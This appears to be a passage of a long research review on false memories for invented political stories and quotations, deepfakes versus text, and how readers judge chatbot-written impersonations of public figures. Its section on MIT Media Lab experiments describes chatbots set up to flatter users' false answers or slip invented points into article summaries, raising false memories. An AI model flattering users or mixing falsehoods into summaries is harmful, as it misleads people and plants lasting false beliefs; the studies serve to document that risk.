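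Murphy and colleagues gave participants five answers to choose from. They counted "I remember seeing/hearing this" and "I don't remember seeing/hearing this but I remember it happening" as memories, but not "I don't remember this but I believe it happened", which earlier surveys had not offered. By this measure, 48% of participants remembered at least one of the two invented stories, and 37% had a specific memory of seeing or hearing one. Adding those who only believed a story brought the total to 63%.

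The fabricated quotations were about as successful as the poster stories, with between 42% and 49% of voters on each side remembering or believing them. But some of the comments that participants added, such as "Angry that the men were innocent", were about the trial, not the campaigner's remark. Murphy and colleagues could not tell which part of the story the answers referred to, so they left the quotations out of their later analyses.

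Asking "do you remember this?" is therefore a poor way to test memory for a quotation, because almost every quotation is tied to an event, and people may be remembering a real event rather than the quotation. It would be better to ask whether the campaigner made the remark. Outside the laboratory, the same confusion could make a fabricated quotation easier to believe, since readers who clearly remember a trial may feel just as confident about an invented reaction to it. These stories also didn't name the speaker, so even a perfect test would have measured memory for what "a pro-life campaigner" said, not for the words of a known person.

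Some participants remembered more than they had read. The poster story said only that a campaign had destroyed its posters, but a 19-year-old "no" voter remembered that somebody had burned them. A 71-year-old remembered finding the story about the other side's posters hilarious at the time.

### Why political fit matters for quotations

Politics affected memory for two of Slate's five events. Liberals' odds of remembering Bush's holiday were 3.2 times those of conservatives, and conservatives' odds of remembering having seen Obama's handshake were 1.9 times those of liberals. Both ratios are imprecise because only 285 of the readers called themselves conservative. For the Bush story, the data are compatible with ratios from 1.4 to 7.3.

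Frenda and colleagues proposed that people easily form a false memory of a politician they dislike doing something they disapprove of, or a politician they like doing something they approve of. They called this match attitudinal congruence. It would explain why liberals and conservatives falsely remembered Clinton's advertisement attacking Obama at similar rates. Liberals liked Clinton but not the attack, while conservatives liked the attack but not Clinton.

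To test the idea, they showed four of the captions to 205 other people, told them that the events had not happened, and asked for ratings on seven-point scales. From these they calculated, for each person and event,

congruence = 6 − |attitude to the politician's party − approval of the act|.

A liberal who gives both Republicans and Bush's holiday a 2 gets a congruence score of 6, the maximum, while a conservative who gives Republicans a 5 and the holiday a 2 scores 3. Liberals' and conservatives' congruence scores differed for the Bush and Obama stories but not for the other two, which matches the pattern among Slate's readers. People also found events with higher congruence scores more realistic, easier to imagine and less surprising. But these 205 people made no memory judgements, so the experiment links congruence to plausibility and relies on earlier research for the link from plausibility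 to memory.

The Irish experiment was a cleaner test because both sides faced the same accusation. Among "yes" voters, 54% remembered or believed that the "no" campaign had destroyed illegal posters, against 38% of "no" voters. When the story was about the "yes" campaign, 40% of "no" voters and 30% of "yes" voters remembered or believed it. Both gaps remained when only people who reported remembering the event were counted. The effect was stronger among people who did worse on a short vocabulary test, which Murphy and colleagues used as a rough measure of cognitive ability.

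Plausibility mattered independently of party loyalty. Among people who did not intend to vote, 35% remembered the story when it was about the "no" campaign and 16% when it was about the other side, probably because the press had already accused the "no" campaign of taking foreign money.

Just before the 2016 presidential election, another team of psychologists asked Americans about the campaign, using a stricter measure and no photographs. Participants read 18 one-sentence news items about Clinton and Trump, six of them false. Only the answer "I remember this happening" counted as a false memory, which excluded people who knew that something had happened but remembered no other details. The rates ranged from 4% to 27% for a given item and party, much lower than in the Slate study.

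Two of the six false items were about things the candidates had supposedly said. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to remember Clinton swearing at a Trump supporter (11% to 4%), but about as likely to remember Trump using a racial slur in Mexico (15% to 16%). The researchers suggested that some of Trump's supporters liked blunt talk and didn't see the slur as a mark against him. Republicans and Democrats may also have found the item equally plausible because they agreed about how Trump talked. Overall, Republicans remembered false items that suited the Republican side more often than Democrats did, but Democrats showed no such bias. Of the Republicans who had backed Trump in the primary, 65% remembered at least one false item, compared with 23% to 39% of other groups.

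The fit between reader, speaker and message should matter at least as much for a quotation as for an event, because a quotation is mostly an account of what somebody thinks. An invented line in which a politician sneers at ordinary voters will seem in character to opponents and out of character to supporters. In the formula, opponents have a higher g, so they will make more false attributions even if both groups forget the page equally fast. Justice Kennedy assumed that people find a self-damaging statement easy to believe, but these experiments suggest that this depends on whether they already disliked the speaker. By the same reasoning, supporters should misremember flattering inventions, such as a noble remark their candidate never made. The only direct evidence of this kind is that 22% of Republicans but 5% of Democrats remembered Trump holding a fundraiser that never took place, for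 the victims of contaminated water in Flint, Michigan.

### Invented speech in text and on video

A deepfake shows a real person saying words they never said, with a moving face and often a voice. People recognise their own experiences partly by their vivid detail, so a deepfake ought to produce more false memories than a printed quotation. Gillian Murphy, who led the Irish referendum study, has tested this several times.

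In the first of these tests, she and a colleague named Flynn showed 682 people false news stories as text alone, text with a photograph, or text with a deepfake. In one story, Barack Obama made invented remarks about Donald Trump. Another described a nonexistent remake of the horror film *The Shining*. They concluded in *Deepfake false memories* (2022) that the videos distorted some people's memories, but not consistently more than text or photographs did. According to an unsigned set of study notes on the first of their two experiments, 1Cademy's *Experiment 1 in "Deepfake False Memories" Results* (2021), a photograph or video increased false memories of the film but not of Obama's remarks, the example closest to a fabricated quotation. In the notes, participants were also more likely to identify the Obama story as fake.

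In *Face/Off*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues told 436 people about real film remakes and invented ones, such as a version of *The Matrix* starring Will Smith. They gave some people a deepfake clip and others only a sentence or two of description. On average, 49% falsely remembered an invented remake, and the video made no significant difference for any of the four films.

The researchers defined a memory very broadly. They counted participants who said that they had seen the whole remake, that they had seen clips or trailers, or that they had "never seen this film, but I've heard of it". The researchers had just described the film to everyone and shown a clip to some, so a careful participant could truthfully choose one of the last two answers. Some answers are harder to explain this way. Of the people who "remembered" the invented *Indiana Jones*, *Matrix* and *Shining* remakes, between 9%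 and 13% also remembered the remake as better than the original.

Two later experiments attributed invented statements to Irish politicians. In the larger one, which Murphy led, more than 2,000 people saw false stories about one of three party leaders. In the deepfakes, the leader said something politically damaging about housing in an interview. The Journal's *People who watched deepfakes of Irish politicians formed false memories of interviews* reports that 23% of those who saw a video "remembered" the story, compared with 22% of those who read it.

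*Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) describes the smaller experiment, for which an undergraduate made the deepfakes with publicly available tools. Here the format did affect false memories. Only 6% of participants falsely remembered the story after reading it, compared with 14% after an audio or video deepfake and 25% after a better deepfake made with a paid service. However, the experiment had only 443 participants, spread over several formats and two politicians.

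| Invented material | Remembered after text | Remembered after deepfake video |
|---|---|---|
| Remake of *Captain Marvel* | 70% | 75% |
| Remake of *The Shining* | 39% | 40% |
| Remake of *Indiana Jones* | 44% | 42% |
| Remake of *The Matrix* | 45% | 39% |
| Interviews with Irish politicians (over 2,000 people) | 22% | 23% |
| Homemade deepfakes of Irish politicians (443 people) | 6% | 14% |

The larger politician experiment deserves more weight than the smaller one, but the paid service's result is a reason to keep the question open, since the tools have kept improving. Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025), in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, reviewed 22 studies of how watching deepfakes affects beliefs, memories and behaviour, and found no settled evidence that deepfakes are uniquely persuasive. Many of the experiments had no text version for comparison, and most measured the effect immediately.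 A video might affect memory for longer than a sentence does, and an immediate test would miss that.

Text alone was often enough to create a false memory. It may also have hurt the politicians more than video did in the larger experiment, where participants' intention to vote for the featured leader fell by 13% after the text and by 4% after the video. Voting intention, however, measures attitude rather than memory.

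### Memory, guesswork or politeness

All of these percentages depend on what people meant by their answers. Someone who chose "I remember it happening" may have been reporting a recollection, a belief or a feeling of familiarity, or may only have wanted to appear well informed.

False reports about the nonexistent film of Pim Fortuyn's assassination depended on how suggestive the question was in *'Of course I remember seeing that film'*, an experiment with 120 people described by Patihis (2016). Even a neutral question, which asked whether there was a film at all, produced false reports from 27% of participants. The researchers suspected that ambiguous questions lead some people to say yes without much conviction. *What's behind crashing memories?*, a later study by members of the same group, found that most people who reported seeing the film only believed they had, and fewer than one in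 ten of the 88 participants gave details that they could not have seen.

Wade, Garry and Pezdek argued in 2018 that researchers should report false beliefs and false memories separately because they are different things. They cited an experiment on getting lost in a shopping mall as a child, in which people rated their false memories, but not their false beliefs, as similar to real memories. By that standard, Slate's figure of 50% is hard to interpret, because the survey didn't let readers report that they believed a story without remembering it.

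Murphy and colleagues added the "believe" option to the referendum survey for this reason. When they set aside everyone who chose it, 34% still reported a false memory of the poster story. This partly answers the objection, but people also say "I remember it happening" about things they know only secondhand.

Ciara Greene and Gillian Murphy used a finer scale in their 2020 paper, *Individual differences in susceptibility to false memories for COVID-19 fake news*. The stories were about the pandemic, not politicians, but the results show how much the measured rate depends on which answers count as false memories. For an invented story about a contact-tracing app, 10% of participants reported a clear memory, 15% reported a vague one, and 9% said they didn't remember it but it felt familiar. Greene and Murphy counted the clear and vague memories, giving about 25%. Counting only clear memories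 would have given 10%, and including feelings of familiarity would have given about 35%.

Some people may say they remember an event because they want to seem informed or tend to say yes. Frenda and colleagues found that readers who remembered more of the true events were more likely to say they remembered the false one. Well-informed readers might have more related memories to confuse with a made-up event, or they might just be more willing to claim knowledge.

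In *Misremembering Brexit*, Greene, Nash and Murphy (2021) tried to separate these explanations among 1,299 British participants. Of these, 44% falsely remembered at least one invented story about Brexit. The researchers measured knowledge of Brexit with a multiple-choice test and asked people how engaged they were with the debate. People who knew more were better at telling true stories from false ones. People who said they were more engaged tended to say they remembered a story whether or not it was true. So some of the false memories in such surveys probably come from a habit of claiming to remember.

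Greene and colleagues used signal detection theory, which compares the rate at which people claim to remember real stories (H) with the rate for false ones (F). Somebody who claims everything raises both. The standard measure of telling them apart is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. This d′ has nothing to do with the d of the earlier formula. In the Irish survey, H was 56% and F was 32%, which gives 0.15 + 0.47, or a d′ of about 0.6. Zero would mean that people remembered inventions as readily as real events, so participants were doing better than that, but not by much. The calculation is rough, because it pools everyone's answers and because some of the real stories had received little publicity. It also can't show whether a particular false claim was a memory or a guess.

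Participants could say where they had learned of an event, which the researchers took as further evidence that they meant what they said. In the Irish survey, 85% of those who remembered a false story picked a specific source, such as television or social media, compared with 94% of those who remembered a true story. But the survey provided a list of sources, and choosing from a list takes little memory.

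Other evidence comes from telling people that they might have been deceived. Frenda and colleagues told Slate's readers that one of the four events was false and asked them to pick it out. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Overall, 63% of readers chose correctly, but only 53% of those who had claimed to remember the false event did. In Ireland, only 31% of those who remembered the poster story later picked it as fake. Anyone who had claimed a memory out of politeness had an easy chance to back down, so politeness is a weak explanation for the answers of those who didn't. False belief remains a good explanation, because someone who believes a story without remembering it has no reason to pick it as the fake.

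A reported memory of an invented story may be correct if the person has seen the story before. In *Debriefing works*, participants who were questioned again were more likely to remember invented stories from the first session than new ones, yet they rated the repeated stories as slightly less true. Some may have been remembering the experiment itself, or a story they no longer believed.

At first, it matters little to the person misquoted whether a reader remembers the invented remark or only believes it was made, because either reader can repeat it. The difference may matter more when someone tries to correct the error, since beliefs usually give way more easily than memories. The strict counts are therefore the better guide to how many false attributions would be hard to correct, while the loose counts, which include mere belief, better show how many people have the wrong idea.

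## Whether readers can tell AI-written statements from a person's real words

False attributions usually begin when someone believes an invented statement is the speaker's own. Psychologists wrote most of the invented material in the experiments on false memory and took care to make it believable. A chatbot can now write an answer for a named politician in seconds. When 948 British adults rated a mix of such answers and the speakers' real ones, they judged the chatbot's to be more authentic.

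### Answers invented for Question Time panellists

Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* ("LLM" means large language model). They took 520 answers by 112 panellists from transcripts of 30 episodes of *Question Time*, a BBC programme in which politicians and other well-known people answer questions from an audience. The episodes were broadcast in 2020 and 2021. About half the panellists were politicians, and the others included business people, journalists and medical experts.

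For each answer, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo write a rival one. The prompt contained the audience member's question and the first paragraph of the panellist's Wikipedia article, and told the model to answer as that person in about 200 words "in a conversational tone". It included no examples of the panellist's speech, so any information the model had about how the person talked came from its training.

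A representative sample of British adults took part in June 2024. They knew that the material came from *Question Time* but not that AI had written some of it. Some participants saw a single answer under the panellist's name, and some saw the real and invented answers side by side. These participants rated each answer's authenticity, relevance to the question and coherence on five-point scales. Others saw a single answer with the panellist's name and the short biography that the model had used, and rated only its authenticity, on the same scale.

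People rated the invented answers higher than the real ones in every comparison. Herbold and colleagues measured the gap with a rank-biserial correlation. They paired each invented answer with its real counterpart and ranked the pairs by how far apart their ratings were. The correlation is the share of the rank total from pairs where the invented answer was rated higher, minus the share from pairs where the real answer was. It would be 0 if people had no preference and 1 if they rated the invented answer higher in every pair.

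| What participants saw | Authenticity | Relevance | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer and the speaker's name | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Both answers side by side | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| One answer, the name and a biography | 0.25 | – | – |

A value of 0.55 means that about 78% of the ranking total favoured the invented answers, and 0.25 means about 63%. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2024), gives the authenticity gaps in standard deviations: 0.66 for a single answer, 0.22 side by side and 0.28 with a biography. The chatbot's lead in authenticity was therefore small once people could compare the answers or read about the speaker. But a fabricated quotation can mislead readers if it seems about as authentic as a real one.

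The researchers also tested whether people would accept any answer under any name. They showed some participants a real answer under the name and biography of another panellist, chosen at random. Participants rated these answers as much less authentic than the same answers under the right name (a correlation of 0.39), and the gap with the invented answers was larger still (0.59). So people did consider whether the words suited the speaker, and they found the chatbot's words a better fit than another panellist's real words. Random swaps are fairly easy to notice, since they can put a politician's answer under an actor's name. A swap between two politicians from the same party would have been a harder test.

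### What "authentic" meant

Herbold and colleagues defined authenticity as the likelihood that the answer was a real utterance by the speaker, but also described it as the degree to which the speaker could have said it. Someone may think a line sounds exactly like a politician and still doubt that the politician said it. Participants who believed that everything came from a broadcast had no reason to suspect invention, so they were probably judging how well the words fitted the person. In the formula (1 − d) × g, their ratings are evidence about g, the tendency to guess that the politician said the line. They don't show how well people can spot a fake when they are looking for one.

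The chatbot's answers may also have been rated higher because they were more polished. The panellists were talking live on television, and the transcripts kept their digressions. In an interview for 404 Media's *Scientists Asked AI to Impersonate 112 Public Figures*, Herbold called the setting "a bit unfair" to them. He said the team had expected the chatbot to do better on coherence, but its higher authenticity ratings surprised him. The researchers ruled out length and spelling errors as explanations, but a tidy answer can also seem more like a politician's official position. Newspapers trim the quotations they print, so a chatbot would probably have less of an advantage over a printed quotation than over a raw transcript.

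The invented answers had a recognisable style, but it didn't lower their ratings. Real panellists said things like "I think" far more often. The chatbot used more abstract nouns and a wider vocabulary, and it often reused every important word in the question. A detection program sorted 89% of the answers correctly. After the researchers revealed that AI had written some of the answers, only seven of the 248 participants who left comments said the answers' neatness had made them suspicious. Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo (2025), in *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations*, found a similar result when GPT-4 wrote comments in the persona of Reddit users arguing about the 2016 American election. Software that mapped the comments by meaning separated the real ones from the artificial ones well, but readers could not tell them apart.

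Knowing the speaker didn't seem to help. Participants familiar with a panellist gave almost the same pattern of ratings as everyone else, although there were too few of them for a firm conclusion. Participants' confidence was about the same for real answers, invented answers and answers under the wrong name.

An invented answer does the most harm when it changes the speaker's position. Participants who saw both the real and invented answers judged about half the pairs different in content and about a third similar, and these judgments had little to do with how authentic the invented answer seemed. The researchers then examined 50 of the 255 pairs that participants had judged different. In 13 of them, the chatbot took a different position from the panellist. In another 14, it answered a question the panellist had dodged, so a reader might think the panellist had made a commitment they had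 avoided.

The 13 pairs are 26% of the sample, and the pairs judged to be different are 49% of all pairs, so about 13% of all the invented answers would misstate the speaker's position. This assumes that the pairs judged to be similar contained no such reversals. The model produced these reversals without being told to distort anything, and each would probably count as a material change in meaning under the Supreme Court's test for altered quotations. Herbold and colleagues did not test whether the answers would still seem authentic if someone told the model which position to take, as a propagandist would.

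### Why written quotations are the hard case

Readers do better when they know that some of the material is fake, but only slightly with text alone. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 2,215 recruited participants, using 32 short speeches attributed to Joe Biden and Donald Trump, half of them real. For the fakes, the researchers wrote scripts, had voice actors read them, and altered real footage so that the president's lips matched the audio. The scripts date from 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT, so the experiments test invented words in general, not AI writing.

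In the first experiment, participants saw each speech as a transcript, an audio clip or one of several kinds of video. They knew that half the speeches were fake, and they learned after each answer whether it was right. The researchers repeated the experiment with people who found it online, and later with new participants and more convincing fakes that used cloned voices.

| How participants met the speech | 501 recruited people, 2021 | 41,313 web visitors, 2021–22 | 1,006 recruited people, 2023, cloned voices |
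|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 43% | 58% |
| Audio | 81% | 74% | 65% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 83% | 74% |

Readers of a transcript have only the words to go on, and in this experiment the words were a poor guide. Groh and colleagues chose the speeches so that half matched the views people associate with each president and half clashed with them, and the real speeches apparently included as many surprising ones as the fakes did. A reader who accepted whatever sounded like Trump would then be right about half the time. Outside the laboratory, a sense of what a politician would say is probably more useful, unless the person inventing the quotation has that sense too. The design might also help explain why the web visitors were wrong about transcripts more often than right. About three-quarters of them lived outside the United States, and they may have known less about the two presidents.

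Fake video can contain clues that text cannot, such as lips that don't match the words or a voice that sounds wrong. These clues help less as the tools improve. In another of the experiments, participants spotted 83% of the deepfakes voiced by actors but only 72% of those with cloned voices. With better tools, people may end up judging video about as badly as they judge transcripts.

All these participants knew they were looking for fakes, but people scrolling through the news usually aren't looking for them. Groh and colleagues therefore showed 200 others ten quotations, clips or videos each and asked only what came to mind. Participants expressed suspicion in 32% of responses to fabricated videos and 6% of responses to real ones, but for transcripts the figures were 7.3% and 4.8%. One participant wasn't sure whether a statement was really Biden's but found it convincing enough. Even the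 small difference for transcripts is uncertain, because the researchers who coded the responses agreed less often about text than about video.

People also seem to expect most of what they see to be real. In the 2023 experiment, some participants saw a set of speeches that was 80% fake, and others saw a set that was 20% fake. The group shown more fakes was less likely to call a given speech fake, and so was 5.8 percentage points worse at catching fakes.

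Fake video is easier to detect than fake text, but it isn't necessarily less persuasive. Of the 22 deepfake studies that Ching and colleagues reviewed, only six compared deepfakes with other formats, such as text. Two found that people rated deepfakes as more credible than text, and two found that they didn't. One of the latter, *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation* (Hameleers, 2024), also tested cheapfakes, which are videos manipulated without AI. The remaining two, Murphy's experiments with false news stories and film remakes, found no clear difference in false memories between text and video. Someone who fabricates a quotation therefore can't count on a video being much more convincing than text, and using text avoids many of the ways a fake video can be exposed.

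### When a statement sounds out of character

Readers without audio or video can still notice that a statement doesn't sound like the speaker. In *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?*, Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025) tested how far an invented statement can stray before people notice. They showed 601 American adults either a real video of Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic Speaker of the House, or one of three deepfakes made from the same footage. In the plausible deepfake, Pelosi called for the parties to come closer together, as she had often done. In the other two, she attacked her own party or praised the Republicans.

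Participants wrote down their thoughts about the video without any hint that it might be fake, and the researchers sorted the comments. Of those who saw the plausible deepfake, 70% accepted it as genuine, and 11% doubted it or were sure it was fake. Of those who saw an implausible deepfake, 39% accepted it, and 39% doubted or rejected it. The remaining comments were about something else, often dislike of Pelosi. Among those who doubted the implausible videos, 47% mentioned the gap between the words and Pelosi's known views, and 42% mentioned signs of manipulation. Readers of a written quotation have no video to inspect, so they can only compare the words with the person's known views.

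Many of those who doubted the plausible video thought that Pelosi was reading a script or didn't mean what she said. One said she seemed "forced to make that video with a gun". Such doubt doesn't prevent a false attribution, because someone who thinks Pelosi was lying has already accepted that she said it.

Republicans and Democrats did not differ clearly in how often they took the Pelosi deepfakes for real, though the estimate is imprecise. Voters in the Irish referendum were more likely to remember or believe an invented story about the other side, but that is a different measure from the one used for the deepfakes. People who said they cared more about accuracy were no better at telling the deepfakes from the real video.

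In *They would never say anything like this! Reasons to doubt political deepfakes* (2024), some of the 829 participants read a politician's speech instead of watching it, which makes the study closer to the case of a written quotation. The researchers had forged the speech to include a radical right-wing populist message. Participants found it hard to tell the deepfake from a related real video, and they doubted it more often because its content was far from reality than because of technical glitches.

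The same instinct leads people to reject real statements. In one of Groh and colleagues' experiments, the real video that people most often judged fake was a recording of Barack Obama speaking privately to Dmitry Medvedev, then Russia's president, near a microphone he didn't know was on. The fake that fooled them most often showed Donald Trump talking about his phenomenal respect for women. Politicians sometimes say surprising things, and those remarks are the most likely to make the news, so a reader who rejects every surprising quotation will reject some of the most important real ones.

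A fabricated statement can also hurt a politician without convincing anyone. *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024), an experiment with 1,187 people in the United States and the Netherlands, found that a plausible deepfake of a leading Democrat was much more credible than implausible ones, but the implausible ones damaged the politician's standing more. PsyPost describes a later experiment by Hameleers's group in which deepfakes lowered support for the politician even among viewers who realised the videos were fake. These experiments measured attitudes, and someone can think less of a politician after watching a video they know is fake without believing or remembering that the politician said those words.

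### Tests with newer models

Most of this evidence is old by the standards of AI. GPT-4 Turbo was more than two years old when Herbold and colleagues' paper appeared in July 2026, and companies had released several generations of better models by then. Hameleers and colleagues tested the Pelosi videos in July 2022, and Groh and colleagues finished their last experiment in December 2023. Current models probably write more convincing imitations than the ones the British participants rated, and users can easily give them a politician's real speeches to copy. The results are therefore better read as a minimum for how convincing chatbots can be now.

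*Can Humans Tell?* (2026), the closest test from that year, used short news texts instead of statements by named people. Its 1,054 participants made 2,318 judgements about whether a text came from a human or a machine. Their average scores for human and machine texts differed by 0.04 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from no difference. Text from small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, fared no differently from text by OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. After about 30 items, people became less accurate and called more texts fake, apparently from fatigue.

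This result shows how little the writing itself reveals, even to people who know a machine may have written it. But it doesn't cover imitation, because a news report only has to sound like a competent reporter, while a fabricated quotation has to sound like one particular person. Herbold and colleagues' test with swapped names shows that readers notice when a quotation doesn't sound like its supposed speaker. Naming a speaker therefore gives readers an extra clue, but it also lends the words that person's authority.

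### Judging a statement and remembering its speaker

These experiments tested whether readers judged a text authentic, not whether they later remembered that the speaker had said it. Participants saw the speaker's name and only had to decide whether the words fitted. A month later, a reader would need to remember the line, or at least its gist, and connect it to the right person without that help. None of the 22 studies that Ching and colleagues reviewed followed up with participants after a delay, and neither did Herbold, Groh or their colleagues.

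Hameleers and colleagues came closest to testing memory, though only through an attention check. At the end of their survey, they asked participants what the Pelosi video had been about. Between 72% and 75% of those who saw a deepfake chose the right description from a short list. About a quarter had forgotten or never taken in the gist of a speech they had watched minutes earlier. The question covered only the message, so it did not test whether they remembered who had delivered it.

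The invented statements that readers find most credible may also be the ones they forget soonest. The chatbot's answers for *Question Time* were on topic, full of abstract nouns and almost free of phrases such as "I think", and people accepted them readily. But Keenan and colleagues found that people remember the wording of jokes, insults and figures of speech best, so readers might soon forget these answers. An invented attack by Pelosi on her own party drew much more doubt, but it would be hard to forget. If readers forgot their doubt before they forgot the line, the less credible invention could lead to more false attributions. *Beyond Credibility* (2025), which reports an experiment with 802 people, makes the related point that researchers often measure deception by asking how credible something is, and so miss the misperceptions and changes of attitude that deception causes.

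Herbold and colleagues' material would suit a direct test of memory. An experimenter could show people the real and invented answers, wait a month, and then ask which panellist, if any, had given each one. The test would also include some answers that nobody had seen, to measure guessing. If people credited the invented answers they had read to the panellists more often than the unseen ones, the difference would measure how much of the error came from having read the invented answers.

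## Whether mixing real and invented material makes an invented quotation more credible

Fabricated quotations usually appear alongside true material. Rosenbaum's were mixed with genuine citations, and the quotations Perplexity invented about the Birmingham refuse workers' strike concerned a real event. The true material presumably makes the false material easier to believe, but people often confuse three independent explanations. Accurate surroundings may make an invented line more believable. A real and respected name may make people more likely to believe whatever the line says. And people may be less likely to notice a change to what they already know if it is plausible. The evidence is strongest for plausibility and weakest for accurate surroundings, although people usually have the latter in mind when they warn about mixing real and invented material.

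### False facts in mostly accurate stories

Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, asked people to read short stories that mentioned facts about the real world, some of them wrong. For example, a character might say that he wants to cross the Atlantic, "the world's largest ocean". After a short delay, participants took a general knowledge test and drew on the stories for their answers, including the errors. They did this more often when they had read the stories more than once.

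The participants knew that they were using the stories, but reading a claim in a story also made them more likely to think they had known it before the experiment. This happened even with errors that people rarely made without reading the story. Similarly, a reader might remember that a particular book attributed a line to a politician and also feel that everybody knows the politician said it. Such a reader might still believe the attribution after learning that the book is unreliable.

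Another team of psychologists later reported detailed rates from the same kind of test. They gave 72 students two stories, each referring to 12 facts. Each story stated four of the facts correctly and four incorrectly. It left out the answer for the other four, for example by having a character mention the world's largest ocean without naming it. They told the students to leave a test question blank rather than guess.

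| Version of the fact in the story | Students gave the false answer | Students gave the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.5% | 51.4% |
| Answer missing | 4.6% | 30.6% |
| False | 36.5% | 21.2% |

Students gave the false answer about eight times as often after reading the false version as after reading a version with no answer. Reading the false version also reduced their correct answers by nearly a third.

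Knowing the right answer beforehand does little to protect readers from errors in a story. In *Creating illusions of knowledge*, Fazio, Barber and colleagues asked participants the questions two weeks before they read the stories. They still repeated errors from the stories on questions they had answered correctly the first time.

Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, found that warning students about errors in the stories also did not reduce their reliance on those errors. Simpler stories, which should have left more attention for checking, made no difference either. Students relied on the errors less only when they had to press a key each time they spotted one, and even this did not remove the effect. Dreyer (2013), in a blog post about the experiments, notes that students still repeated about 5% of the errors they had noticed. In a related experiment, students repeated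 more errors when the stories were presented more slowly.

These experiments show that a false fact can survive in an otherwise sensible text, but not that the true facts helped it survive. Every participant read a mixture, and nobody compared the same false fact in an otherwise accurate story and in a story full of errors.

When David Rapp and other psychologists put false facts into stories with unrealistic settings, like those of fantasy and science fiction, readers relied on them less than on false facts in realistic stories. Readers may have found it easier to keep track of where the facts came from, or they may have read more sceptically. This is some support for the idea that believable surroundings make an invented item more credible. However, people in two other experiments picked up more errors from a plain list of sentences than from a coherent story, although they found the story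 more engaging. An invented quotation may therefore be believed in a list of quotations, where there is no story to absorb the reader.

### Chatbots that add false details

Two experiments from the MIT Media Lab studied the effect of false details that people encountered in conversation. In the earlier one, *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 200 people watched a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera film of an armed robbery in a shop and were then randomly assigned to one of four groups. One group answered 25 yes-or-no questions in a written survey, five of which contained something false. For example, one asked about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. Two other groups answered the same questions from what they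 believed was an AI police chatbot. One chatbot moved on to the next question after each answer. The other used a language model that the researchers had told to agree with the participant and reinforce the answer. If someone accepted the car, it congratulated them and added that the camera had probably recorded the vehicle. The control group answered no questions at this stage.

All four groups then answered 25 questions about the film and answered them again a week later. The table shows the average share of the five false details that participants accepted.

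| How participants were questioned | Straight afterwards | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Not questioned | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The agreeable chatbot produced more false memories than the survey or the scripted chatbot, and its users were about twice as confident in their false memories as the control group was in its own. A week later the chatbot's effect had not faded, but the gap between its users and the control group had shrunk from about 26 percentage points to 16 because the control group had more false memories than before. Answering questions about the film may itself have suggested a few false details.

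The experiment didn't test whether AI makes falsehoods more credible by mixing them with truth, though it has been cited as evidence of that. The survey and both chatbots used the same 20 ordinary questions and five misleading ones, so the false details were surrounded by the same amount of truth. The differences came from how the questions were asked, and above all from the praise. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a politician said a half-remembered line, and is told that yes, it was a memorable speech, would be in a similar position.

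The later experiment is closer to a quotation, because it asked people what a document had said. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) gave 180 people a news article each. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, the article was about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. After a short unrelated task, the participants split into five groups of 36. One group did nothing further. The other four either read a summary by OpenAI's GPT-4o or discussed the article with it, and the model was either honest or mixed false points in with the true ones. Everyone then judged whether each of 15 points, ten real and five invented, had appeared in the original article.

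People who had talked to the misleading chatbot accepted the most invented points and recognised the fewest real ones. They were also the least confident in their memories overall. Pataranutaporn and colleagues report that the misleading summary also increased false memories, but according to Hedrih the increase was small enough to be due to chance. An unsigned blog post about the experiment, *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, puts the rate of false memories in the misleading chatbot group at 2.92 times the control group's.

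The post also reproduces a message in which the chatbot, discussing security grants for small shops, mentioned rumours that the grants were "a pretext for funding complex surveillance systems", then asked for the participant's view on balancing security and privacy. Anyone who answered the question had to think about the rumour as if it were part of the story, which may explain why conversation worked better than a summary.

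Participants who accepted an invented point falsely attributed it to an article, not a person. The experiment had fewer than 40 people in each group and tested them straight afterwards, so it provides little evidence of how large or lasting the effect is. It also doesn't show whether true material makes the inventions around it more credible, since both misleading groups were given a mixture of true and false points. A comparison with a chatbot that got almost everything wrong would have helped, because people might have stopped trusting it.

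### The same words under different names

In the 1930s, psychologists began studying how a famous name affects people's judgement, using false attributions. Muzafer Sherif (1935), in *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception*, asked students to rank short prose passages attributed to different well-known authors, though all were by Robert Louis Stevenson. The students tended to rank a passage higher if it carried the name of an author they admired.

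Irving Lorge published a similar experiment with political and social opinions in 1936. Participants rated how much they agreed with a series of quotations and how much they respected various public figures. Some weeks later they rated the quotations again, this time with one name under each, either the real author's or someone else's. People agreed more with a statement when it carried the name of somebody they respected. Some participants saw Thomas Jefferson's remark that "a little rebellion now and then is a good thing" under Lenin's name.

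Solomon Asch (1948) argued in *The Doctrine of Suggestion, Prestige and Imitation in Social Psychology* that people judge a statement differently depending on its supposed author because they understand it differently, not because respect for the author carries over to the words. He gave students the same statements and asked them to explain what each one meant. Students who thought Jefferson had written a line about rebellion took it to mean peaceful political agitation, while those who thought Lenin had written it took it to mean violent revolution.

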